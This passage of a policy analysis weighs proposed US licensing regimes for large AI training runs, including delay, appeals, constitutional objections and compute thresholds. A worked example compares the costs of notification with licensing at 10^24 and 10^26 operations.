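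To build expertise, S. 5616 required staff with knowledge of AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules. The Center's bill allowed higher pay in many posts, which would help with recruitment, but skilled staff would still lack proven tests. ARI replies that the alternative is worse, since the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. That is a good argument for outside standards, but it does not show that an agency can already judge every application for a training run.

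Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. Under S. 5616, a developer that went through a review, a second review and an appeal to the Secretary could wait about nine months. If compute requirements fell threefold a year, a competitor could by then match the model with less than half the compute. Mowshowitz also worries about slow decisions, but he criticises the Center's bill for giving companies several chances to overturn a refusal. He thinks it is most important to avoid letting someone train or release a dangerous model. A fair appeal need not increase that risk if the refusal stays in force until the appeal ends.

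Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". His objection is stronger against the bill's release permits than against its hardware and training permits, which mainly govern conduct rather than speech. The bill's emergency powers were also very broad, since the President could have seized model weights or declared a general moratorium on the basis of an emergency lasting up to a year.

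### The same threshold with two different duties

A low threshold can be reasonable for a notification but unreasonable for a licence. Suppose 200 training runs a year exceed 10^24 operations, and 20 of those exceed 10^26. A notification takes a developer two working days to prepare, and training can start at once. A licence takes 60 days. Three officials spend five working days each on every application, and they wrongly refuse one in 20.

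| | Notification at 10^24 | Licence at 10^24 | Licence at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Total waiting time | None | 12,000 days | 1,200 days |
| Officials' time on reviews | None required | 3,000 working days | 300 working days |
| Runs wrongly refused | None | 10 | 1 |

Under a notification rule, developers together spend 400 working days on forms, and the agency gets a list of projects it can ask about. A licence requirement at the same threshold stops ten harmless projects every year and delays the rest by two months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations removes 90% of these burdens, but the agency then gets no advance notice of a dangerous run of 3 × 10^25 operations.

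A heavier duty also needs more exact wording. A laboratory that trains a model on protein sequences and scientific papers might not be able to tell whether the law would call the model general-purpose. If it only has to notify, it can file a form to be safe and lose two days. If it needs a licence, it must either wait 60 days for permission it may not need or start training and risk prosecution. LawAI notes that Congress can write a threshold definition into a statute and let an agency add a more detailed one. For a licence, the agency would have to publish the detailed definition before the duty begins and answer questions about doubtful cases quickly.

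The Center for AI Policy's bill partly reflected this by requiring registration at 10^24 operations and permits only for high-concern systems. Developers could calculate exactly when they had to register, but the bill defined high concern largely in words. Apart from the benchmark scores, a system was of high concern if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or was "at or very near the frontier" of AI development. A developer might therefore have to guess whether starting a run without a permit was a crime.
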